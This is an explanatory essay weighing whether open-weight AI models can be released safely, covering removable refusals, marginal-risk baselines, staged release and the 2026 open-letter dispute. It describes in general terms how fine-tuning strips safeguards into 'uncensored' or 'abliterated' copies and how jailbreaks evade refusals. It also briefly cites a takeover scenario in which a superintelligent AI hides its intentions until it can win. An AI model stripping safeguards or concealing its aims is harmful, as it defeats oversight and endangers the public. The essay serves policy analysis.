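# Can open-weight AI be released safely, and is the time to work out how running out?

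## Open weights, and the argument that time for safe release is running out

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and change. Most of the capable ones now come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French company Mistral have also published weights. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights to itself, and users can reach the model only through a service the developer controls.

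Open weights give startups, universities and governments a strong AI system that no supplier can switch off, but they also give that system to anyone planning a cyberattack. In September 2025, three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argued in an essay for the AI publication Transformer that openness and safety can go together, but that there is little time left to work out how.

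### What a holder of the weights can do

A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them many times to produce a probability for each possible next word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large model has billions of them. They start out random. Training repeatedly makes small changes to them to improve the predictions, and they stay fixed once training ends. The weights contain everything the model has learned, and the program that runs it is short and usually public, so anyone with a copy of the weights has the model.

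The model's ability to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same file. Developers teach a model to refuse a request for, say, a nerve agent recipe by training it further, which changes the weights again. They can't add a separate safeguard that only they control.

Someone who uses a closed model sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer can screen and record each request, suspend the account, or replace the model overnight with a more cautious one. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case. In September 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could detect this because it oversaw the system the model ran on. It banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its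 safeguards (measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm).

Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own machine, where the developer can't see what they do with it, and can leave out any filter the developer supplied. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a bit more on data they choose, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A hospital might do this to get a model suited to its paperwork without sending patient records abroad. Other people do it to remove the model's refusals, and they share the results as "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions. CBS News counted more than 8,000 results for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

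Some open-weight models run on a personal device, but Hedlin notes that others require specialised hardware, so in practice only people who own or can rent such hardware can use the largest ones. A company that rents it out could in principle monitor for misuse, but a customer who doesn't want to be monitored can take the same weights to another company or country.

People often call open-weight models "open-source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software has public code and a licence that lets others reuse and alter it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of the term, sets similarly demanding standards for AI. Most "open" AI releases leave out the training data, the full code, or both, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what went into it. They can still fine-tune it, which is why the safety dispute is mostly about weights.

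Licences offer less protection than one might hope. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used the models for military work.

The comparison with software is also misleading about security fixes. Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* contrasts AI models with ordinary software, which openness generally makes more secure because many people read the code and fix the flaws they find. Those fixes work because users want them. A bank that learns of a hole in its software installs the patch, but someone using a model to write malware will keep the old version rather than install one that refuses.

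In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) identify three properties that make open-weight models difficult to release safely, and the dispute centers on these properties. People can modify copies of a model however they like and use them without oversight. The copies also spread through mirror sites, torrents and peer-to-peer networks, and the developer can never recall them.

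The trouble with open weights comes mostly from the combination of undetected misuse and copies the developer can't repair. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, also work on closed models. But the developer of a closed model may notice the jailbreak in its records, and can then close the account and repair the model for every user at once. When someone jailbreaks an open model on their own machine, the developer doesn't see it, and a repair reaches that copy only if its owner chooses to install it.

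The benefits of open weights also come from these properties, so it is hard to remove the risks without losing the benefits. A university can modify a model to work in a language that no company supports. Use without oversight gives people privacy. Because nobody can recall the model, a supplier cannot withdraw it or change its price after a hospital has come to depend on it. Independent experts can also look for risks, biases and vulnerabilities in a model they hold, a benefit that *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, on the OECD's AI policy site, lists under transparency and accountability.

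### The argument, premise by premise

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an essay by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, dates from mid-September 2025. Transformer's weekly issue of 19 September, *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda*, includes it among that week's pieces. The essay condenses their longer report, *Beyond the Binary* (2025), which is dated 30 July and has been on the preprint server arXiv since February 2026. In July, OpenAI's first open-weight language model since 2019 was promised but delayed. By September, OpenAI had released it as gpt-oss and hundreds of uncensored versions were in circulation, which gave the essay a fresh example.

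Set out as premises and a conclusion, the essay's argument runs as follows.

1. Capable open-weight models are coming. Governments from Brussels to Beijing promote them, and on one plausible trajectory they keep closing the gap with closed models.
2. People can remove the safeguards. Jailbreaking or fine-tuning a released model takes little skill or money, and copies spread quickly.
3. Developers decide alone whether to release, and by no shared standard.
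4. A serious misuse could end openness itself. The dangers may become clear only after the incident, and public opinion could then turn quickly.
5. Stronger safeguards, better-prepared societies and common standards for release could together make openness safe, but building them takes time.

The conclusion is that, without substantial progress on the measures in premise 5, each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public", and time to work out how to release open weights safely is running out fast.

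The first premise needs little defence a year later. In 2025 the speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* already described a strong new open model every few weeks since January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek caught the world's attention. Whether open models are also gaining on the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day, has to be measured. The authors called it only one trajectory.

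Of the cases supporting the third premise, gpt-oss is the best. OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing. It deliberately fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, assessed how dangerous the result was, and concluded that gpt-oss did not pose "substantially" greater danger than existing models. This is a judgement about marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what existing models, tools and information already make possible. Özcan and colleagues grant that this standard may seem sensible but object, with good reason, that the baseline keeps rising. If each developer may go a little beyond what is already public, each release raises the baseline for the next. After ten releases, the public may hold something that nobody would have agreed to publish in one step, even though no release was "substantially" more dangerous than the one before. DeepSeek and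 Alibaba followed within weeks with models of similar capability, without showing any comparable tests.

A second case, from the July report, is weaker. Anthropic had flagged its model Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, updated in May 2025 and free to download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of capability. Özcan and colleagues take this to show that one company can judge a capability too risky to open while another gives away something as good or better. They concede that the index does not match whatever Anthropic tested, which greatly weakens their argument, because a model can be better at programming but worse at virology. The case still supports the narrower point that no outsider could tell which company was right, since Anthropic had not disclosed its tests and thresholds.

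Premise 4 is a political forecast addressed to supporters of open weights. The Centre for Future Generations has since backed it with the example of nuclear power, where accidents reshaped public acceptance and regulation for decades. Open weights are a harder case, because a government can shut down a reactor but not a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A backlash would stop future releases and frighten off hospitals and universities, but whoever caused the incident would still have their copy.

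The remaining premise, premise 5, has the least support. The essay names two sorts of safeguard for open weights: designs that resist tampering, and "machine unlearning", which tries to selectively erase dangerous knowledge from a model. It reports the criticism that such methods either damage useful abilities or fail against a determined attacker, and replies that it is far too early to dismiss them. That may be right, and it justifies funding research, but it is far from enough reason to expect the research to succeed.

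The claim that openness and safety are compatible is also more modest than it sounds. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Near the top, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as they now apply for access to medical databases. The authors ask whether some future models might be unsafe to release under any tier, and they accept that nobody should release those. Someone who values open weights because anyone can have them might fairly answer that the models in the upper tiers are closed models that more people can access.

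Özcan and colleagues also concede that by July 2025 nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model. They warn against mistaking this for evidence of safety, but that warning is too strong for the models already in circulation. If thousands of uncensored copies have been available for a long time without a catastrophe, that is some evidence that those models, at their level of capability, do not easily cause one. The evidence is imperfect because unmonitored use leaves few records. It is hardly evidence at all about models that can do something none of the earlier ones could, which are the models Özcan and colleagues are worried about.

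### Making "the window is closing" testable

Even if all five premises are true, it does not follow that time is running out. They establish that a danger is approaching and that preparation takes a while. Time is running out only if the danger is approaching faster than the preparation is advancing, and none of the premises compares the two speeds.

Nor do the authors define the word. The report has one window for "meaningful intervention" and another, a "narrow" one, in which societies can still prepare while threats remain comparatively limited. In the institute's later submission to the European strategy, the window is the one for setting up governance, and it narrows as capabilities advance. Behind all of these is a race between two clocks, and it is easy enough to write down. Pick one dangerous capability, described precisely enough that people could agree on whether a model has it.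 Let D be the time from today until an open-weight model reaches it. Let R be the time people still need, working at full effort, to have adequate safeguards, defences and standards ready for it. The window W is the difference:

$$W = D - R$$

W is the longest that people can delay and still finish in time. If W is four months, they can wait four months, then work as fast as possible and finish just as the dangerous model appears. If W is negative, they will be late whatever they do. "The window is closing" then means that W is shrinking, a claim that evidence can support or refute.

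D has two parts. Closed models have usually reached a given capability first, and open ones have followed after a delay, the capability lag. Write C for the time until a closed model has the dangerous capability and L for the lag, and the window becomes

$$W = C + L - R$$

The numbers in this example are invented. If closed models will have the dangerous capability in 18 months and open models trail them by a steady 6, D is 24 months. If getting ready would take 20 months at full effort, the window is 4 months. But suppose governments and developers work at half effort, so that each month that passes removes only half a month from the work remaining.

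| Months from the start | C (closed model gets there) | L (lag) | D = C + L | R (work remaining) | W = D − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| 8 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| 18 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 11 | −5 |

The window closes after eight months even though the lag stays the same, because D falls by a month every month while R falls by only half a month. So a finding that open models are no longer catching up would not by itself refute the essay. If the lag and the forecast don't change, W stays constant only if preparation goes at full effort. A shrinking lag shortens the window. If the lag had dropped from six months to three at the start, the opening window would have been one month instead of four. A longer lag, a later forecast, or a discovery that makes preparation quicker would lengthen the window.

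The example gives a reason to be less reassured by the lag than many people are. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open model, for several years now and probably for years to come, and treats those six months as time for warning and preparation. In the table, the warning comes at month 18, when the closed models arrive, with eleven months of work remaining. Even if everyone works at full effort from that day, they finish in month 29, five months after the open models arrive. Six months' notice would be enough only if fourteen of the twenty months' work were already done.

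The post is about AI takeover rather than misuse, and its author imagines well-behaved closed AI systems doing much of the preparation. If AI systems can do that work many times faster than people, R could collapse within the six months and the example would support the opposite conclusion. But this applies only to work that AI can speed up. The essay recommends getting every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders, which involves laws and commercial interests as well as software.

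Anyone putting in real numbers would need a separate W for each danger, because a model may learn to find software flaws long before it can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and the defences against the two have little in common. The window may therefore be closed for one danger while it is still wide open for another.

R also depends on how the three remedies fit together. Suppose tamper-resistant safeguards need 30 months, social defences 20 and release standards 12, and all are developed in parallel. If all three are necessary, R is 30 months. If good defences and standards can make up for weak safeguards, R is 20 months. If tamper-resistant safeguards are necessary but turn out to be impossible, R is infinite and there was never enough time. Özcan and colleagues write that the remedies "need to reinforce one another", which fits either of the first two cases and so leaves open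 whether R is 30 months or 20 in this example.

Delay also weakens some remedies more than others. A tamper-resistant design that arrives a year after a dangerous model is no help against that model, because the unprotected weights are already public. A late release standard can govern only later releases. DNA screening, even if it starts late, works against every copy of every model from the day it starts, because anyone who wants to build the pathogen has to order the DNA. The most urgent measures are therefore those that must be in place before a model's weights are published.

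Others in the dispute would change different terms of the equation, or distrust it. Some see openness as a route to safety because outside researchers and defenders with their own models get ready sooner, which makes R smaller. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) makes a cautious version of this case, in which releases are staged according to the evidence, and more than 70 companies signed a letter making a bolder version in July 2026. Others want restraint above some level of capability, which makes D larger. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects bans but reserves the term "public good" for open models without dangerous capabilities. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* takes a third view, that restrictions should wait for evidence that meets a minimum threshold of confidence.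 By that rule, a forecast of D is a poor reason for restrictions until someone can show how reliable it is.

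## Is each release an uncontrolled experiment?

Özcan and colleagues call each new release "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". "Uncontrolled" could mean that the experiment has no comparison group, which is the statistical sense, or that nobody can stop it, which is the everyday sense. A good drug trial is controlled in both senses. Researchers get everyone's consent beforehand and compare what happens to patients on the drug with what happens to patients on a placebo. They also decide in advance which results would make them stop, and they can stop because they hold the supply of the drug.

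An open release has almost none of this, but a closed release lacks much of it too. Anything missing from both is not an argument against open weights in particular.

| | Closed release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | None for harm to outsiders | None |
| Measured outcomes | Partly: the developer sees requests, but rarely what follows from them | Barely: download counts and publicly shared copies |
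| Consent of the people at risk | No | No |
| Rule for stopping | Some developers have one | Some developers have one, but it is useful only before release |
| Ability to stop | Yes | Only for future models |

A company with a closed model could give a new version to a random half of its customers and compare the halves. It would learn little about harm, because the victim of a cyberattack may never have used the model. That victim hasn't consented to the risk either, whether the attacker used an open or a closed model. Few technologies have had the consent of everyone they put at risk. Nobody asked pedestrians whether they agreed to cars, and societies relied on traffic laws and driving tests instead. So the complaint about consent is mostly that developers decide alone what to release, which is also true of closed models.

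The two kinds of release start to differ in how well their use can be measured. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people download gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, but that count doesn't show what they do with it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that sites such as Hugging Face make it possible to track many open models and the versions people derive from them, but someone planning a crime has no reason to upload theirs. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) suggest watching how people abuse comparable closed models and inferring what they probably do with open ones. They admit that this doesn't close the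 gap in measurement.

The largest difference is that researchers can stop an experiment. Some developers have stopping rules, but these have no effect once a model's weights are public. Under Meta's rules, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists them, the company doesn't release a model it rates a high risk, and it stops developing one it rates critical. Tse and colleagues have a "red zone" in which a developer suspends release, but if a model turns out to belong there after release, they can offer only responses by others. When researchers halt a drug trial, they can't undo the doses patients have taken, but nobody gets another. After an open-weight release, people can keep using the model even if the developer wants them to stop.

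A fairer charge, and still a serious one, is that each release is irreversible and nobody is well placed to measure its results. The word "experiment" suggests that nobody knows how a release will turn out, which is wrong for a model much like those already in circulation. It also makes keeping models closed sound like the tested option, but an economy that rents nearly all of its AI from a few companies would be untested too.

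### What one release adds

How experimental a release is therefore depends on what it adds to existing models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step procedure for assessing this marginal risk, adapted from the way computer security experts analyse threats. One of its two worked examples is an attacker who uses an open model to find flaws in software automatically.

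1. **Name the threat.** Say who would do what, and with which resources. Here it is a lone hacker, a small group or a state looking for flaws to exploit. Kapoor and colleagues want the threat to be narrow. Writing malware is a different one and needs its own analysis, although people often lump the two together as "cybersecurity".
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers have long had fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks, and free attack toolkits such as Metasploit. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
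3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first and patch what they find. They build protection in layers, so that one flaw doesn't give an attacker everything, and some pay rewards to outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.** In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using an open model this way. They also doubted that a closed model would be much safer here. Searching for flaws is a legitimate job, so a developer reading the requests would have to tell the locksmiths from the burglars.
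5. **Ask how easily defences could adapt.** Language models can extend the reach of a widely used fuzzer, for example, and Google already used them to help explain what a piece of malware does.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence won't change dramatically as models improve.

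They concluded that the marginal risk was low. In their other example, fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak, so the procedure doesn't clear every release. Before open models, people already made such images in Photoshop, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000 of them. But people can fine-tune an open image model to depict one particular person, and others can then use the result without any skill. Some of these models run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues thought it hopeless to stop the spread of the general image models, but feasible to act against the versions made for this purpose and the sites that distribute the pictures.

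Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. A study might explain in detail how a model could help a scammer, for instance, without examining whether email filters would catch the scam anyway. The incomplete studies had therefore not established an increase in risk, though Kapoor and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the risks are small.

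The verdict on software flaws is now out of date. It rested on the assumption in step 6 that better models wouldn't upset the balance. By August 2026, Astral Codex Ten described AI systems as very good, "maybe superhuman", at hacking, and reported that the industry expected open models with dangerous hacking abilities within a year. This doesn't count against the procedure, which includes redoing the analysis when its assumptions fail, but the 2024 result shouldn't be cited as if it covered today's models.

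The procedure has acknowledged limits. It doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, or count what the public loses if a developer holds a model back. It also can't handle dangers that nobody has thought of, since step 1 requires a named threat. This is the biggest gap for anyone who takes the word "experiment" seriously, because surprises would be the most likely result of an experiment on the public.

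### Twenty small steps

Özcan and colleagues object that each release raises the baseline for the next, and some invented numbers show how quickly small steps add up. Suppose developers publish 20 open models in a row, each 4% more capable than the one before. Each developer compares its model with the previous one and concludes, reasonably, that it isn't "substantially" more dangerous. After the twentieth release, the public has a model with

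$$1.04^{20} \approx 2.2$$

times the capability it started with. If a strong new model comes out every three weeks, 20 releases take about 14 months.

The percentages also hide the absolute size of each increase, which depends on the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) compares a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, which would be a disaster, with a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, which few people would notice. In the sequence of 20 models, the first and last developers both report a 4% increase, but the first adds 0.04 of the starting capability and the last adds 0.084, about twice as much.

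Risk does not always rise in step with capability. A model that is 2.2 times as good at summarising contracts is no threat, and defences may have improved over the same 14 months. But risk can also rise faster than capability. If a model becomes useful to a bioterrorist only at 1.65 times the starting level, all of that danger comes with the thirteenth release, at 1.67. That release is a 4% improvement like every other, so a developer who looks only at the size of the step has no reason to pause there.

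This problem, often called the "boiling frog", appears in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and in much of the writing on AI risk since. The obvious solution is to keep the baseline fixed. Suppose a regulator sets it at the start of the sequence and allows an increase of 50%. The tenth release passes at 1.48 times the baseline risk, and the eleventh fails at 1.54. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. In practice, developers use different baselines and don't always specify which, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how the total risk could then rise undetected. For open weights, the *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would rule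 out judging a release by comparison with earlier open releases.

A fixed baseline has a drawback that its supporters tend to leave out. The developer of the twentieth model can't do anything about the other 19. If it withholds its own, the public still has a model at 2.1 times the starting level, and people with legitimate uses for the new one go without it. The marginal question is therefore the right one for that developer, but the wrong one for a government or standards body, which could have acted on the whole sequence. Tse and colleagues address both by having developers assess each release on its own and periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

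The researcher David Krueger rejects outright the idea of judging releases by their marginal risk. In *marginal risk is bs*, he imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct would still be unacceptable if another laboratory were just as careless. He adds that a developer can always pass a marginal test by taking smaller steps at the same pace, and that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by 10%.

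The point about smaller steps is right, and it is the best reason to limit the rate of increase as well as the size of each step. Krueger notes that he has not seen anyone propose such a limit. The laboratory comparison works less well for open weights. Each careless laboratory adds a separate chance of a pandemic, but a second open model as capable as the first mostly gives a criminal an opportunity he already had. Krueger partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that risks from different developers overlap, so adding them up overstates what each one contributes. The ten companies get to 10% only if each goes beyond the others. If nine of them are catching up with the tenth, their releases expose the public to little new risk.

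Releasing a model similar to existing ones still adds some harm, particularly when developers use each other as an excuse. Some companies' safety rules let them weaken their safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, a practice that GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines. The company may misjudge the competitor's model, which it can't properly test. If many companies have the same rule, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their safeguards at once. Accidents such as bad medical advice also become more common as the number of users grows, whatever else is on the market.

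### What a year's delay is worth

None of this uses the fact that a release is permanent. Two papers analysed other permanent decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area that nobody can restore afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers found that if people may learn more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

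An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to weights. A developer with a new model is considering the next two years. If it publishes the weights, the public gains 1 unit a year. If it offers only hosted access, where people use the model on the developer's computers, the public gains 0.6 units a year. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and publishing the weights would then cause a loss of 20 units. A year of hosted access reveals whether the model is dangerous.

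| | Publish now | Host for a year, then decide | Host for both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in year 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected gain in year 2 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 | 0.6 |
| Expected loss | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 1.56 | 1.2 |

Staged release, shown in the middle column, is clearly the best option. The developer gives up 0.4 in the first year but avoids an expected loss of 2. Staged release is also better than permanent hosting, because nine times out of ten the model is harmless and the developer eventually releases the weights.

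At a lower chance of 3%, publishing now is worth 1.4 and hosting for both years is worth 1.2, so a developer who considers only those two options will publish, even though staging is worth 1.59. Henry identified this mistake. People who replace uncertain quantities with averages, and ignore what they might learn, make irreversible choices too often. Below a chance of about 2%, though, waiting a year loses more than it saves, and the developer should publish at once. The chance may realistically be that low for a model well behind ones that are already public and apparently harmless.

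Staging helps only if the developer learns something during the year. If it learns nothing, it can either host for a second year or publish a year late with the danger unchanged, which is worth −0.4. Partial learning may not be enough. Suppose the hosted year exposes only half of all dangerous models, and the developer publishes whenever no danger appears. The plan is then worth 0.58, less than half the value of permanent hosting. With these numbers, publishing after a year with no sign of danger beats never publishing only if the year exposes at least about 82% of dangerous models.

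Hosting a model for a year before releasing its weights shows the developer what people ask for and which jailbreaks work, but it may miss many other problems. People planning something terrible may stay away from a service that keeps records, and ordinary customers won't strip out the safeguards to see what is underneath, so the developer has to do that itself. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not development went ahead. That is only partly true of AI models, because outsiders can find some flaws only when they have the weights, so delaying release also delays some of the learning. Giving the weights to vetted researchers first would recover some of it.

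Developers sometimes stage a release. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first brought in vetted security partners to evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access to the hosted model, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so the company is describing its own conduct.

Now suppose that a rival will publish an equally capable model whatever the developer does. If the technology is dangerous, the loss of 20 comes anyway, so both options carry the expected loss of 2. Publishing now is worth 2 − 2 = 0. Staging is worth 0.6 + 1 − 2 = −0.4, which is 0.4 less, because withholding the weights in the second year would not prevent the loss and the developer publishes them regardless of what it has learned.

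The argument "if we don't, someone else will" works this way, and it is valid on these numbers. But it can easily be used to justify too much. If the rival's model is as good and as open, the public already gets most of the benefit of open weights from it, and loses much less than 0.4 when the developer waits. A developer who counts the rival's model in the risks but not in the benefits is choosing its baseline to suit itself.

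The example also shows what an agreement could achieve. The outcome is 1.56 if both developers stage their releases and 0 if both publish immediately. Each does best by doing what the other does, so if they care about the whole loss, they only need to trust each other. But companies don't bear the whole loss. A developer that counts only a tenth of it values publishing now at 1.8 and a joint delay at 1.56, so it will publish even if it fully trusts its rival, unless somebody imposes a rule.

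### Waiting for the first accident

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks that AI safety advocates shouldn't spend their political effort on such a rule yet. He doubts that open weights can last. In an August 2026 post, he argues that governments resist preparing for disasters but readily react to them, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during COVID. He concludes that early action takes a lot of political effort and usually fails, so advocates should attempt it only where waiting for the first signs of disaster would be too late.

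A takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition, in his view, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Criminal hacking doesn't meet it, because hackers with open models might do billions of dollars' worth of damage, and the resulting panic would lead to a ban long before the internet collapsed. He expects bioterrorism to follow the same pattern. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and an anthrax mailing that killed two people would be enough to make governments act. He also thinks that the coalition for open weights is strong, that fighting it now would fail and use up the goodwill of those who tried, and that supporters of open weights deserve the chance to show that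 defenders can cope.

Alexander gives the best counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times takes about nine doublings. Suppose, for illustration, that effectiveness doubles every four months and that serious attempts happen at random, once every two years on average. The nine doublings then take three years, and there is a 22% chance that nobody makes an attempt in that time. If effectiveness doubles every two months, the chance is 47%. But Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If attempts become twice as common, the chances drop to 5% and 22%. He also expects hacking alone to get people's attention. That seems likely, though a government frightened by hackers might regulate hacking and do nothing about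 biology.

His plan has two further weaknesses. First, somebody has to notice that an open model was involved, and without a developer's records investigators would need to find the machine or get a confession. More seriously, although Alexander is probably right that governments would react before the worst happened, new models would keep coming out while they prepared a ban, and the ban couldn't recall them. On the four-month schedule, if governments took a year to pass a law after an attack at double effectiveness, effectiveness would have risen to 16 times by the time the law took effect.

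His advice may still hold for advocates, who have limited influence and may have better uses for it. But these points count against treating the advice as a reason for governments or developers to wait. A developer can host its own model for a year without using any political influence.

### Openness until the evidence is in

Alexander thinks early restriction isn't worth the fight. Ben Brooks, writing in AI Frontiers in August 2025, thinks it would be wrong. He wants the law to permit powerful open models by default, and to restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less burdensome means. He would require at least as much evidence as he thinks people would insist on before restricting speech, groceries or electricity.

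One reason he gives is that developers aren't the only line of defence, since banks block suspicious payments and suppliers control the ingredients of weapons. Another is that rules about liability and licensing burden open developers more, because they can't control what others do with their models and so can't easily show that they comply. He also objects to the alternative, which he calls "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent essential tools from a handful of firms and can't inspect or adapt them. Plenty of people want to adapt such tools, and by then developers had shared more than 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 derived from Meta's Llama.

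The case relied partly on a factual claim that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". For hacking, that was much easier to believe in August 2025 than it is now. The case also relied on a principle. Brooks writes that risk depends on the probability of harm, its consequences, and how confident people are in those estimates. In the two-year example, this principle could lead a developer to publish because it knows too little. If the developer puts the chance of danger at 10% but has little confidence in that figure, it might treat the chance as 2%. Publishing now is then worth 1.6 and staging 1.592, so the developer publishes, even though its ignorance was the original reason to wait a year.

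Whether that is a mistake depends on why confidence is low. If people gave similar warnings about earlier models and nothing happened, the true chance is probably below 10%, and Brooks has a point. If confidence is low because nobody has tested the model properly, the developer should test it. Groceries and electricity are poor comparisons, because a shop can recall bad food and a utility can cut the power. Brooks concedes that open models may be impossible to withdraw, but he doesn't adjust his standard of proof to account for this.

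Delay can also do permanent damage, and on this point his argument is the stronger one. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as those of an investment. If hospitals and public agencies build everything around one closed supplier while they wait for open weights, they may never switch back, and the loss from the year of waiting would then exceed the 0.4 in the example. A law that kept open models permanently behind the frontier might cause this, though a developer who stages one release for a year probably wouldn't.

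Brooks is also less opposed to precaution than his paper's title suggests. He would accept requiring frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute, and document their reasons for releasing. If such an evaluation could reveal the danger at once, it would be better than the hosted year, because the harmless models would be released immediately and the dangerous ones would stay hosted, for a total of 1.92 instead of 1.56. But under the duties he lists, a developer told that its model is dangerous could write down why it disagrees and publish the weights the same day, unless the report also met his standard for a restriction and the government acted first.

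## Do attackers or defenders gain more from open weights?

Hospital security teams and criminals can both use a model whose weights are published. If it helps the security teams more, publishing the weights could make the public safer, and anyone who counts only the harm from misuse will hold back models that would have protected people.

Twenty-five companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, made this claim on 24 July 2026 in an open letter to American policymakers, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

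Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend. Little more than a week earlier, OpenAI's Dean Ball had said open models were ungovernable once published, according to LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight* (2026). Anthropic declined to sign. LeMagIT counted 77 signatories within days, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August.

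### The letter and Amodei's reply

The signatories give three reasons why openness might be safer. Outsiders who can examine a model will find its weaknesses and help to repair them, as they do with open-source software. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. And an economy that depends on a few closed models is vulnerable if one of them is breached or fails in ways that outsiders can't see. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they don't think this justifies a ban.

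Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He doesn't want a ban either. He points out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models wouldn't stop terrorists and criminals from using them. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to go through mandatory safety tests before release. He agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he sees no reason to assume that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and gives biology as an example.

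The two sides are closer than their public quarrel suggested. Both support rigorous evaluation, but the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the evidence before release. His approach is safer because nobody can recall released weights. But he expects too much of the tests when he writes that they should settle questions such as whether attackers or defenders gain more. A test can only show what a model can do, such as help an amateur grow a virus, and not how soon a vaccine would be ready or how many hospitals install their security updates.

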